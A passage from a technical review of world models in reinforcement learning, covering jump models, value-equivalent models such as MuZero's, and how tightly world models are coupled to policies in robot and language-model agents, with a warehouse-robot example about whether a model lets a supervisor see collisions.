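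Option models have the same limitation. An option, such as "drive to the loading bay", is a policy with rules for when to start and stop. Its model predicts where the robot will be when the option ends. Each new option needs a new model, which Asadi, Misra and colleagues raise as an objection. However, these models can describe an agent that reacts. For example, a jump model of the policy that matches the coin predicts a win every time.

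Jumps also save a lot of computation. To cover 95% of the γ = 0.99 distribution, a one-step model needs a 299-step rollout, while a γ-model needs a single pass. By the formula of Janner and colleagues, chaining 29 shorter jumps with a γ = 0.9 model would cover the same 95%. They point out that long jumps do not eliminate compounding error. The training targets include the model's own samples, so errors build up during training instead of during a rollout.

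Better training methods have greatly reduced this problem. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) tested jump models on a maze task, with average jumps of 5 to 100 steps. As the jumps got longer, the accuracy of the best methods stayed about the same. At 100 steps, their error in estimating values was nearly 10,000 times smaller than that of naive versions of the same methods. Each model in that comparison had only one fixed policy to learn.

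### When one-step models hold up

*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the best theoretical comparison, shows that either one-step or multi-step models can perform better. It studies linear systems, in which each new state is a weighted sum of the old state and the action, plus noise. It compares an ordinary one-step model, a one-step model trained on a multi-step loss, and a direct multi-step model.

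When the models could see the whole state, all their errors shrank in proportion to 1/N, where N is the amount of data, but for large N the one-step model had the smallest error and the direct multi-step model the largest. The true system applies the same rule at every step, so a one-step model has to learn only that rule. A direct model learns separate weights for each number of steps ahead, so its disadvantage grows with the horizon.

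The order reversed when the models saw only part of the state. A single reading of a robot's position, for example, does not show which way it is moving. In one case, disturbances in the real system eventually faded by about 10% per step, but the one-step model learned a rate of about 1%. Even unlimited data would not remove this error, and applying the model repeatedly makes it worse. In a control test with a 20-step horizon, only the direct multi-step model produced a controller that kept the system stable. All the models saw only the latest observation, so a one-step model with a memory might have done better. The same two orderings appeared in one nonlinear system.

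*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) also found, using robot data, that the better training method depends on how far ahead the model predicts. The study reproduced part of the Robotic World Model, a system that predicts how a robot will move. It compared one-step training with training on eight-step rollouts, and tested both on recordings not used in training. One-step training was more accurate at one step, but at 368 steps its error was 5.9 times that of rollout training.

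The factor of 5.9 makes the model trained on rollouts look better than it was. On one pair of held-out recordings, its normalised error at 368 steps was 0.54, compared with 0.94 for predicting the average of the training data. The model trained on single steps had an error of 3.8, so by then it was much worse than predicting the average.

Other comparisons measure how well an agent performs with the model. The Diffusion World Model generates a whole series of future states and rewards at once. The survey *World Models* reports that agents using this model performed 44% better on simulated movement tasks than agents using one-step models. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with it did not get worse even when the simulated horizon reached 31 steps.

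The largest gains come from long tasks. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta et al., 2026) used jump models to plan over sequences of existing policies, such as "go to this corner, then to that one". In long navigation and block-moving tasks, this succeeded about three times as often as planning single actions with a one-step model of the same architecture. This is strong evidence for planning with jumps, but it does not show how much of the gain came from more accurate predictions, because the planner was also choosing between larger units of behaviour. The results also depended on the existing policies. In the largest maze, three of the five types of policy never succeeded alone, and planning raised their success rate to at most 3%.

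### Telling the model which policy to expect

A jump model that takes a description of the policy as input does not need retraining for every new policy. Farebrother and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five types of policy, with the policy's goal and the length of the jump as inputs. Each model therefore generalises across the goals of one type of policy, but the experiments do not show that it can predict a policy of a different type.

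One-step models can benefit from the same information. Although the true transition function is the same for every policy, a network of limited size can't be accurate everywhere, so it helps to know which situations are likely to come up. *Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a recurrent network that reads the states and actions so far and summarises the policy as a vector, which the world model takes as an extra input.

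On three simulated robot tasks, this reduced the average normalised error in estimating policies' values from 0.51 to 0.21. Part of the gain came from having a memory, since an ordinary model with the same kind of recurrent unit had an error of 0.37. In another test, each model was used to pick the best of 20 versions of a policy. On average, the policy-conditioned model's choice closed 71.7% of the gap between the average version and the best one. The ordinary model's choice closed 11.5%, less than the 30.2% from taking the last version.

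Chen and colleagues also tested 11 policies that were absent from the training data. The policy-conditioned model was more accurate than the ordinary one, and its advantage grew as the training data included more varied policies. The benefit of adapting to a new policy rose at first with that policy's distance from a training policy, then fell. Chen and colleagues hope that a model trained on walking and running could adapt to jogging. But if a policy takes actions that nobody has tried, describing the policy to the model can't supply the missing facts about what those actions would do. *WHALE* (2024) applies a similar technique to visual models and identifies differences between policies as a primary source of error in new situations.

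### Harm in the middle of a jump

Even when a long-jump model is accurate, its samples may rarely show the event a supervisor most needs to see. Suppose each step now lasts one second, and the robot has a 0.2 chance of bumping a worker 20 seconds into its trip, with contact lasting one second. A jump model with γ = 0.99 lands on that second with probability 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.008. Given the 0.2 chance of a bump, only about one sample in 600 shows it. A person watching accurate step-by-step rollouts would see it in one trip out of five.

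Drawing many more samples gives the average time in contact, but not how many trips include a collision. The average is almost the same whether one trip in five has a five-second contact or every trip has a one-second contact. Farebrother and colleagues note that jump models preserve average visits to states but not statistics about whole trajectories.

Jumps can also hide the model's mistakes. In the maze tasks, some sampled jumps went through walls. A sample that puts the robot on the far side of a wall looks normal, and only the path would show the mistake.

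An action-sequence model is easier to inspect, because a person can ask for the state after one step, two steps and so on. For a jump model, engineers could add to the state a marker that stays on after any collision. Every sample from later in the trip would then show whether a collision had happened, but the engineers would have to decide before training which harms to mark.

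## Value-equivalent models: keeping only what matters for reward

One answer to objective mismatch is to train the model only to predict values correctly, ignoring errors that don't affect them, like the wrong colour for a parcel. Such a model can be smaller and easier to learn, but the designer has to decide before training which policies and rewards it is for.

### The definition

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea its standard form. A model here is a reward function together with a transition function. Choose a set of policies, Π, and a set of functions, 𝒱, each of which gives every state a number. A model is value-equivalent to the environment with respect to Π and 𝒱 if its Bellman updates, written B̂, match the true ones:

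B̂_π v = B_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

The functions in 𝒱 stand for the guesses at a value function that a planner might want to improve. If the model has the rewards right, the condition for a policy that always takes action a comes down to

Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

So the model needs only the right average of v over the next states. Suppose there are three possible next states, to which v assigns the values 0, 1 and 2, and the environment always moves to the middle one. A model that moves to either outer state with equal probability also gives an average of 1, so it meets the requirement even though it never predicts the actual next state.

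If we add a second function, which is 1 in the middle state and 0 in the other two, the coin-toss model fails because it gives an average of 0 and the true average is 1. Only the true probabilities give the right average for both functions.

In general, each new policy or function adds conditions and removes none, so the set of acceptable models can only shrink or stay the same. The true model meets every condition. If Π contains all policies and 𝒱 all functions, only the true model is acceptable, and if the chosen kind of network cannot represent it, no acceptable model remains. Adding a weighted sum of functions already in 𝒱 does not change the set of acceptable models, because a model that gets the average of each function right also gets the average of their weighted sum right.

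### How fast the choice narrows

For each state and action, a transition function needs |S| probabilities. They sum to 1, so |S| − 1 of them are free. With 20 states and 5 actions, that makes 19 × 20 × 5 = 1,900 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove a limit on how many stay free once the model has to be value-equivalent for m policies and k functions:

free numbers ≤ |S|(|S||A| − mk)

The policies must be linearly independent in every state, and the functions must also be linearly independent, so m can be at most 5 here and k at most 20. Five policies, each always taking a different action, reach m = 5.

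| Functions (k) | Limit with five policies | Limit with one policy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 20 | 0 | 1,600 |

The formula doesn't account for probabilities summing to 1, so some of these limits are a little loose. The last column matters most for separating a model from a policy. Even when 𝒱 contains every possible function, equivalence for a single policy fixes only 19 numbers in each of the 20 states, or 380 in all, and can leave the other 1,520 undetermined. This is because the updates for one policy depend only on the average result of the actions it mixes, and not at all on the actions it never takes.

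### The case for leaving things out

As long as the set of acceptable models is large, the designer can pick a simple one. Maximum likelihood training does not use this freedom. Grimm and colleagues prove that when a network is too small to represent the environment exactly, the model with the highest likelihood may not be value-equivalent, even if the network could represent one that is. Maximizing likelihood trades off accuracy across all predictions, including those the planner never needs.

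They tested this on three small tasks: moving through four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. An agent that acted at random collected the data. They trained one model by maximum likelihood and one for value equivalence, learned a policy inside each, and ran the policies in the real task. They also varied how complex a model could be, mainly by limiting the rank of its transition matrices. Over 30 runs of each setting, the value-equivalent models led to better policies throughout, with the largest advantage under the tightest limits. This is good evidence for the principle when model capacity is limited, but the tasks are tiny and the limits were imposed artificially.

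More recent evidence comes from *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026), which used a grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six do not, such as a colour and the positions of two distracting objects. The researchers added noise to the true dynamics, either only in the irrelevant numbers or mainly in the relevant ones. Two of the resulting models differed by only 1% in total error. Planning succeeded 97% of the time with the model whose errors were all in the irrelevant numbers, which did as well as a perfect model, but only 37% of the time with the other.

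A model can also omit details that the agent is too limited to use. If the agent's value function distinguishes only "at the depot", "in an aisle" and "at the loading bay", then a model with the right probabilities of moving between these three areas is as good for that agent as a model of every metre of floor.

### Matching value functions alone

A designer may not know which functions to put in 𝒱. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) removed the need to choose. Repeated Bellman updates turn any starting guess into the policy's value function, so they asked only for that end point to be right:

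V̂^π = V^π for every π in Π

Many models can meet this condition even when Π contains every policy, and all of them are good enough for optimal planning. Some deterministic policy is always optimal, so if every deterministic policy has the same value in the model as in the environment, the best one in the model is also optimal in the environment. This guarantee fails if Π omits even one deterministic policy, because that policy may be the only optimal one.

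Such a model can still be wrong about much of what a person would want to know. The researchers drew one at random for the four-rooms task, and its rollouts contained many diagonal moves, which the agent cannot make. The errors balanced out, so every policy still had the right value. A planner would do as well with this model as with an accurate one, but a person watching its rollouts would form false beliefs about how the agent can move.

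Grimm and colleagues also prove that if some part of the state, such as the background of an image, never affects any policy's value, a model can give that part any behaviour and still be properly value-equivalent.

### A warehouse model without bumps

When the reward counts only deliveries, bumps are background in this sense. Suppose a model records only deliveries, with probability 0.9 for the short route and 0.8 for the long one. A policy that takes the short route with probability q earns an expected reward of 0.8 + 0.1q per trip, which gives it a value of 1.6 + 0.2q at γ = 0.5. The model gives this value exactly for every q, so no model could predict reward more accurately, but it does not predict whether the robot will bump a worker.

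Suppose the warehouse now decides that each bump costs c. The short route is worth 0.9 − 0.2c per trip and the long route is still worth 0.8, so the short route is better only if

0.9 − 0.2c > 0.8, that is, c < 0.5

Someone who has only the delivery model can't work out this threshold, because the model fits both a warehouse where the short route never leads to a bump and one where every trip does. If the bump probability is b, the threshold is 0.1/b, which is 10 for b = 0.01 and 0.1 for b = 1.

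If the cost is put into the reward before training, the robot would correctly avoid the short route, but its supervisor still could not read off from a value-equivalent model how often people get hurt there. With c = 5, the short route has an average reward of −0.1 per trip, and the model only has to get that average right. A route with a delivery probability of 0.4 and a bump probability of 0.1 has the same average, since 0.4 − 5 × 0.1 = −0.1, so the model need not distinguish the two.

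Adding one function to 𝒱 would solve the problem. Let g be 1 if the last trip included a bump and 0 otherwise, and keep the original reward. The true Bellman update of g for the short route is 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.0. A model in which bumps never happen gives 0.9, so including g rules it out. But the designer has to think of bumps before training, just as with the collision marker for jump models.

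Averages also hide risk, since an average of −0.1 could mean a certain small loss on each trip or a small chance of a disaster. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) prove in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that a properly value-equivalent model is not enough for optimal planning when the planner must account for this difference. They define a stricter equivalence that works for every risk measure but is intractable to learn. Their practical version works only for risk measures that the designer has chosen.

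### How MuZero trains its model

MuZero is the best-known system whose model fits this description. To choose a move, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in the model and spends more time on those that look promising. At each point in the tree, the search takes the action with the highest score:

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here c is a weight (unrelated to the cost of a bump), Q(a) is the average value found so far for action a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total over all actions. The policy network outputs the prior π(a). An untried action with a prior of 0.9 gets a bonus 90 times as large as an untried action with a prior of 0.01, so the search rarely explores moves to which the policy network gives a low prior.

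For training, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play and runs the model forward K steps with the recorded actions. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, write the loss for a stretch that starts at time t as

L_t = Σ_{k=0}^{K} (ℓ_policy + ℓ_value + ℓ_reward)

Each term is a cross-entropy, which is small when the predicted distribution puts its probability where the target does. The targets are:

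- **Policy:** how the search divided its visits between the actions at time t + k.
- **Value:** the discounted sum of the next n real rewards, plus an estimate of the value from then on.
- **Reward:** the reward that the agent really received.

No term in MuZero's loss compares the predicted latent state with the real next state. Information missing from the latent state increases the loss only if it makes one of the three outputs less accurate. Two of the three targets depend on MuZero's own policy, which also generated the recorded play, so changing the policy changes both the data and the targets.

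Grimm and colleagues showed that, for a simplified version of this loss and under a smoothness assumption, the squared error in proper value equivalence is at most a constant times the average loss. Reducing the loss therefore lowers the upper bound on that error, but only for the behaviour policy. The guarantee of optimal planning requires proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies, and an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 5²⁰ of them, or about 95 trillion.

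The researchers stored some of MuZero's past policies and trained the model to predict their values accurately too. This produced a small but significant improvement in the median score across 57 Atari games.

### Testing MuZero's model apart from its policy

In 2020, Grimm and colleagues suggested that MuZero may do well because its training covers enough policies and functions to approximate what planning requires. Jinke He and colleagues tested this by training agents with different random seeds on three tasks: 30 agents on Cart Pole (the pole-balancing task) for 100,000 steps each, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander for 1 million steps, and 20 on Breakout for 500,000 steps. They saved each agent's weights at intervals during training.

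They began with the easiest case, using the model to predict the rewards of the policy that had collected its data. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, even though MuZero trains its model to predict that far ahead. So the model is not fully value-equivalent even for that policy.

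The model does worse for other policies, with larger errors for action sequences that the behaviour policy was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to get clearer with more training, perhaps because the behaviour policy became more predictable and so produced less varied data.

No sensible policy would choose many of the unlikely sequences, so errors about them may not matter. He and colleagues therefore also used the model from one point in an agent's training to evaluate the agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This is a problem for planning, because a planner can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict a higher value for it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps is too short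 for policies to earn different rewards.

The final experiment tested the model in search. The researchers replaced MuZero's value network with random rollouts in the model, so that the network could not make up for the model's errors. They ran the search with and without the policy prior, then repeated both versions using the true dynamics.

| Environment | Search without the policy prior | Search with the policy prior |
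|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Some success, but far below search with the true dynamics | Better than the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy network alone |

Even where search with the prior helped, it helped much less than search with the true dynamics. In Cart Pole, the model's prediction errors were smaller when the prior guided the search, because the search stayed closer to actions that the model was trained on. The policy in MuZero therefore saves time and also keeps the search away from the model's worst errors. An engineer who takes the model out to use it elsewhere loses this protection.

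The test is somewhat harsh because random rollouts consist largely of actions that the behaviour policy would avoid, which is where the model is least accurate. The complete MuZero, with its value network, played substantially better than its policy network alone throughout training. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the agent better internal representations of values and policies, and less by predicting the results of new plans.

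They also caution that all three environments were deterministic and fully observable, and that the results do not carry over directly to other methods, certainly not to those that add losses to MuZero's.

*VPFlow* (2026), a newer method, has the same dependence on familiar actions. It uses value equivalence to learn a model from fixed data, then trains a policy inside the model to reach goals. The policy is trained for high predicted value, with an extra loss term that keeps it close to the behaviour in the data.

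### Why it can help to predict more

Anand and colleagues had already studied MuZero agents that must also predict things with no direct bearing on reward. They used Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game, then played levels they had never seen. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in a game, to 1, the highest.

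| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, which learns values without a model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with an added value-equivalent model, not used for planning | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also reconstructing images | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with a self-predictive loss | 0.64 |

The last three agents have self-supervised losses, which take their targets from the observations rather than the reward. The contrastive loss trains the model to pick out the real future frame from unrelated ones. The self-predictive loss compares the predicted latent state with the one the network computes from the real future frame. MuZero's own loss does not include this comparison.

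These extra self-supervised tasks raised the score by up to 0.14, though they should have wasted capacity if a model needed to learn only what affects reward. Decoded images suggest that plain MuZero's latent states tended to lose the positions of characters and enemies that matter for the score. A perfect value-equivalent model would keep those positions, but a network trained on reward alone may not learn to find them. The gain also depended on varied data, and with only ten training levels the self-supervised losses made hardly any difference.

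The first three rows are consistent with what He and colleagues suspected. Learning a value-equivalent model raised the score by 0.09 without any planning, and the complete MuZero added only 0.05 more.

Wang, Fan and Huang found a more extreme case in their grid world. They trained small neural networks as models and varied how much each of the twelve numbers describing the state counted in training. The standard model, which weighted all twelve equally, led to 75% success. When they dropped the six irrelevant numbers, success fell to 4%, even though this model had the smallest average error on the numbers that mattered. The researchers say its rollouts drifted away from the kind of states it had been trained on. Giving extra weight to the moments when the agent picked up the key or opened the door raised success to 79%.

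A model that looks accurate can also fail on rare events. Another of their models learned from 12,000 random moves, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the model gave a probability of 0.19 that the agent was carrying it, too low for the door to open in the model's rollouts. Planning with this model never succeeded. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), which studies world models written as code, describes a similar failure. One model matched the environment to within a billionth everywhere it was tested, but it lacked one rule, and planning with it received almost no reward. The paper points out that value-equivalent training does not fix this kind of poor coverage, because the data contained no examples of the rule.

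### A loss that prefers too little randomness

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that MuZero's loss and several related losses can favour a wrong model over the true one when the model's predictions are stochastic. The fault is in the loss itself, so more data does not remove it.

For example, suppose the next state is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, so its average value is 5. The loss is the squared difference between the value of a next state drawn from the model and the value of the real next state. Even the true model draws the wrong state half the time, so its average loss is ½ × 10² = 50. A model that always predicts a third state worth 4 has an average loss of ½ × 6² + ½ × 4² = 26. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the second model, even though its average value is 4 instead of 5.

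The excess comes from the model's own randomness. The true model's values have a variance of 25, which the loss includes as error. Voelcker and colleagues estimate this variance by drawing several samples from the model, then subtract it from the loss. The true model's loss falls to 50 − 25 = 25, which is lower than the other model's unchanged loss of 26.

The corrected loss fixes the training of the model but not of the value function, which MuZero trains with the same loss. It makes values right on average over the states that might follow, but planning requires them to be right for each state. The researchers therefore recommend training the value function with an ordinary value-learning loss.

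In tests on 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss reliably gave the most accurate values unless the environment was almost deterministic. On seven harder tasks that involved moving a simulated humanoid or dog, the correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss for the humanoid but made less difference for the dog.

MuZero avoids the fault because its model is deterministic, so the fault can't explain the failures He and colleagues found, in which both the models and the environments were deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic latent model can give the right one-step values even in a random environment. It only has to predict a state whose value equals the average, such as a state worth 5 in the example. But such a model is a poor guide to what will happen. If half the robot's trips ended in a collision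 and half did not, the model could predict a single state of middling value, which might correspond to neither outcome.

### When the reward changes

When the warehouse starts penalizing bumps, the reward changes but the physics stays the same. Anand and colleagues tested this kind of change with Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks and 26.5% of attempts at new ones. After training on 45 tasks, it succeeded in 77.2% of attempts at the training tasks and 17.7% at new ones. Reconstructing images, which had helped with new levels in Procgen, made almost no difference here.

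One explanation they offer is that training on particular rewards makes the model over-represent whatever those rewards depend on, so value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks. The experiment does not establish this, because the agents had other handicaps. They were not told the new reward, and their data came from behaviour aimed at the old tasks.

Wang, Fan and Huang isolated the effect of the reward much better. In the first version of their grid world, the colour in the state has no bearing on the task. In the second, the colour determines which of two squares is the goal and which is a hazard. With a model that had heavy noise on the colour, the agent succeeded 97% of the time in the first task and 82% in the second, where it sometimes walked straight into the hazard. With a model that had the same amount of noise on a different, irrelevant number, it succeeded 97% of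 the time in both. Because the success rates in the first task were the same, the agent's performance there could not have revealed that one of the models was dangerous.

Yu and colleagues conclude that a world model's accuracy means little until its developers declare which policies, value functions and outcomes it must get right. They call this declaration a decision contract. In the warehouse example, a contract that listed bumps would have shown, before anyone relied on the delivery-only model, that it was inadequate.

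Some recent methods try to widen what the model covers. *MrCoM* (2025) trains one model across many scenarios and reports strong generalisation between them. Its training objective combines a term that ties the model to policy learning in all the scenarios with a term that preserves information about the state. Other methods are more selective about what they model. *Model What Matters* (2026) takes this approach with language agents, whose observations can be long pages of text. Its loss covers only selected parts of each observation, weights some of those parts more than others, and is combined with the loss that trains the agent to act.

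The most direct way to make the model serve more rewards is to include more of them. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues explain in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) that a single goal reveals little. In a maze with one exit, the optimal value of a square is γᵈ, where d is the number of steps to the exit. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so the values cannot show which of them a move leads to. With a second exit elsewhere, many of these ties disappear.

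They prove that exact value functions for enough goals leave only one possible model, the true one. In a deterministic environment, a single goal is enough if it gives every state a different value. In a random environment, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states. For 20 states that means 20 goals, which is also the number of functions at which Grimm and colleagues' limit reaches zero.

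## One network or two: how closely current agents tie model and policy

Value-equivalent training ties a world model to a policy through the loss. Engineers can also tie the two by sharing weights between them, or by passing states between them in a format that suits only one policy. Current designs range from a single network that does both jobs to a standalone predictor that any agent can query.

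### Three arrangements in language-model agents

For an agent that works on websites, a state is the content of a page, an action is a click or a form entry, and the world model predicts the next page. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, describes three ways to connect such a model to a policy.

In the tightest arrangement, one language model serves as both policy and world model, and only the prompt changes. A program called RAP prompts the same model to suggest actions, predict their results and rate those results, then searches over the answers. This let a 33-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4, which reasoned step by step without search, on block-stacking puzzles. The format of the states isn't a problem, because the same network writes and reads them. But a single mistake can affect both roles. Suppose the model predicts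 that the "Continue" button opens a review page, but the button actually places the order. The model may suggest clicking it because of that mistake, and checking the action with the same model's prediction will repeat the error. If engineers train the network further, prediction errors feed directly into the policy's updates, and the two tasks compete for the same weights, often without anyone noticing. Any change to the policy may also change the world model.

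A looser arrangement gives the world model and the policy a shared backbone, the large network that does most of the processing, and a small set of extra weights each, called an adapter. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) built such a system, DWELL, in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*. They froze a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, then trained one adapter to predict and another to act. A fault in the backbone affects both roles, but a fault in the prediction adapter reaches the policy only through the predicted states and rewards. Because the backbone is frozen, the two roles don't compete for its weights. They do compete in designs that keep training the backbone, so engineers have to balance two losses. Engineers can replace the policy adapter and keep the world model, but a new backbone would probably mean retraining both adapters.

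The third option is a separate predictor that accepts a state and an action from any agent. Its errors can affect the policy only through its output, and engineers can enlarge either network without changing the other. But the policy has to work with states exactly as the predictor writes them. If the real shop lists the items in the cart and the predictor writes only "cart: 2 items", an agent that needs the names will choose badly, with no warning that anything is wrong. A new policy may also visit pages that the predictor handles poorly. In *From Word to World*, a single model of WebShop worked much better for some agents than for others.

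### Robots: simulators and world-action models

Separating the world model from the policy used to be standard in robotics. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the policy was a small network that took the world model's latent state as input, and its weights were never trained on the prediction loss.

Many robot world models are still separate simulators, which take an image and a sequence of commands and generate video of the result. Engineers use them for planning and for testing policies. The simulator and the policy do not compete for capacity, but the simulator's errors reach the planner through the video. The video can look fine even when the arm in it does not follow the command, so *ACWM-RM* (2026) scores generated video on how well it follows the action as well as on visual quality. The problem matters most when the policy changes. *ActTrail* (2026) describes two projects,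 WorldEcho, which tests simulators on actions an expert would not take, and WorldSync, which trains them on more varied actions. A new robot uses a new action format, so the simulator needs some data from that robot.

World-action models instead learn to predict future observations and actions together. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) distinguishes four designs:

| Design | How prediction affects action | Does the robot generate video while acting? |
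|---|---|---|
| Cascade | A separate module works out which actions would produce the predicted frames | Yes |
| Video features | The policy reads a video model's internal features | Usually not in full |
| Joint generation | One model generates frames and actions | Depends on the system |
| Auxiliary prediction | Predicting video during training shapes the policy's weights | No |

In a cascade, a wrong frame leads to a wrong action, but the prediction loss trains only the module that predicts frames. In joint generation, the same loss also trains the part that produces actions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that in WorldVLA, which generates images and actions in one sequence, action quality is sensitive to prediction errors. Retraining a joint model to act differently can also change what it predicts.

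Some systems, such as World Tokens (*From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, 2026), drop the video branch after training. This saves computation but leaves a supervisor with no predicted video to examine. Even a system that does generate video may show only the predicted result of the action it is about to take. To see the predicted result of a different action, someone has to be able to set the action by hand. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) trains its network to allow this. Half of each batch trains the network as a policy, a quarter as a world model and a quarter as a value function. The network's role depends on which items it receives and which it has to fill in. τ₀-WM combines joint prediction with an action-conditioned simulator.

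### Imitating a future and comparing actions

Yu proves that a robot can predict the future before acting without weighing consequences. A world-action model that learns only from demonstrations predicts a future from the history so far, then infers the action that goes with that future. With ideal training, it will choose each action exactly as often as the demonstrator did, and so will a policy that copies actions without predicting anything.

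The warehouse shows why. Suppose an operator sent the robot by the short route on 70% of trips, choosing at random. Bumps happened on 14% of all trips, always on the short route. The other 86% were bump-free, made up of 56% by the short route and 30% by the long one. So when the model predicts a bump, it infers the short route with certainty, and when it predicts no bump, it infers the short route with probability 0.56/0.86, or about 0.65. Its overall chance of taking the short route is

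0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × 0.65 = 0.70

which is the operator's own rate. Selecting a good future barely helps. If engineers make the model always start from a bump-free future, it still takes the short route 65% of the time and bumps someone on 13% of trips, because most short trips end without a bump.

A planner with an interventional model sets the route and then predicts a bump risk of 0.2 for the short route and 0 for the long one. If each bump reduces the reward by 5, the planner always takes the long route and gets a reward of 0.8 per trip. The imitator's average reward is 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.17.

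The imitator's network already contains the information the planner needs. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a bump on the short route is 0.14 × 1 / 0.70 = 0.2. The two systems differ here in how they use the probabilities, since only the planner fixes each action in turn and compares the results.

The proof that imitators match the demonstrator assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation, networks that can represent the true probabilities, and a model that samples futures without bias. It also assumes that both imitators see the same history. The planner has an advantage only if the demonstrator was suboptimal and the data reveal what each action causes. In Yu's example with one untried action, copying the demonstrator can fall short of the best reward by ½, twice as far as choosing by coin toss.

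Real networks have limited data, and Yu accepts that predicting futures may help them learn faster or make better use of video. A higher benchmark score for a world-action model therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it doesn't show that the model compares actions either. To test that, researchers would have to have the model predict the outcomes of several actions from the same state, check each prediction, and see whether using the predictions to choose an action improves the result.

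### Experiments on sharing

*Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* tests whether learning the results of given actions improves a robot policy. Its system, OneWM, has a video part and an action part that exchange information. The researchers compared it with two variants of the same design. The video part received no actions in one variant and only the policy's noisy, half-generated actions in the other. OneWM also trained on examples with the true actions. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies things like camera angle and room layout, OneWM succeeded on 59.3% of attempts, against 53.4% and 52.5% for the variants. On RoboCasa365, a set of household tasks, it scored 36.7%, against 28.3% for the variant without actions.

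Learning to act also improved OneWM's video predictions. But the paper cites the opposite result from Cosmos 3, a model whose video got slightly worse when it also trained on actions. Information flows differently between video and actions in the two systems, so neither result establishes what would happen in other designs.

In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the same weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model as a world model and as a policy, one after the other, using the household tasks of ALFWorld. They trained the world model either to reproduce the exact text of the next state or by rewarding predictions close to it in meaning. They trained the policy by rewarding success at the task.

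| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| World model only, rewarded for meaning | 32.7% |
| Policy only | 78.3% |
| World model on exact text, then policy | 60.8% |
| World model rewarded for meaning, then policy | 84.4% |

World-model training can help a policy that shares its weights or hurt it badly, depending on the method. The effect of policy training on the world model matters more to anyone who wants to use the world model later. On 512 held-out transitions, policy training alone made the network worse at predicting the next state than before any training. When the network was first trained with a reward for getting the meaning of the next state right, it kept most of its improvement in prediction after policy training.

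Xu and colleagues examined the weights to find out why policy training did not erase the earlier world-model training. Each layer reads some features of its input and writes others to its output. They found that policy training read many of the same features as world-model training but wrote to largely different ones. This may be why the earlier training survived, though they say they can't establish the cause. Removing the part of the policy update that wrote along the world model's 500 main output directions did not lower success on familiar types of task (91.7%, compared with 87.0% before). Keeping only that part lowered success to 60.4%. Continuing some world-model training during the policy stage raised success on familiar tasks to 90.4% but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 81.8% to 79.5%.

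The DWELL experiments tested whether it helps for the policy and world model to share a state format. In the standard version, the policy reads the world model's latent states directly. In a "bridged" version, which is otherwise the same, the world model keeps its own format and a small learned adapter translates its states for the policy. With the bridge, the success rate fell from 53% to 38% in the box-pushing game Sokoban, from 51% to 42% in the ice-crossing game FrozenLake, and from 39% to 31% in a navigation task. Each figure averages three training runs, and the bridged runs in Sokoban varied a lot, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Both versions had separate adapters on the same backbone, so the result is evidence for a shared format more than for shared weights. A world model did not always help. In navigation, a method that learned from real experience alone reached 73%.

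None of these experiments compares one shared network with two separate networks of the same total size.

### Agents that can consult a world model

A separate world model is useful at decision time only if the agent consults it sensibly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do so in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, using nine vision-language models on FrozenLake, Sokoban, navigation and robot manipulation tasks. At each step, the agent could act or first try the action in a world model. The world model was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

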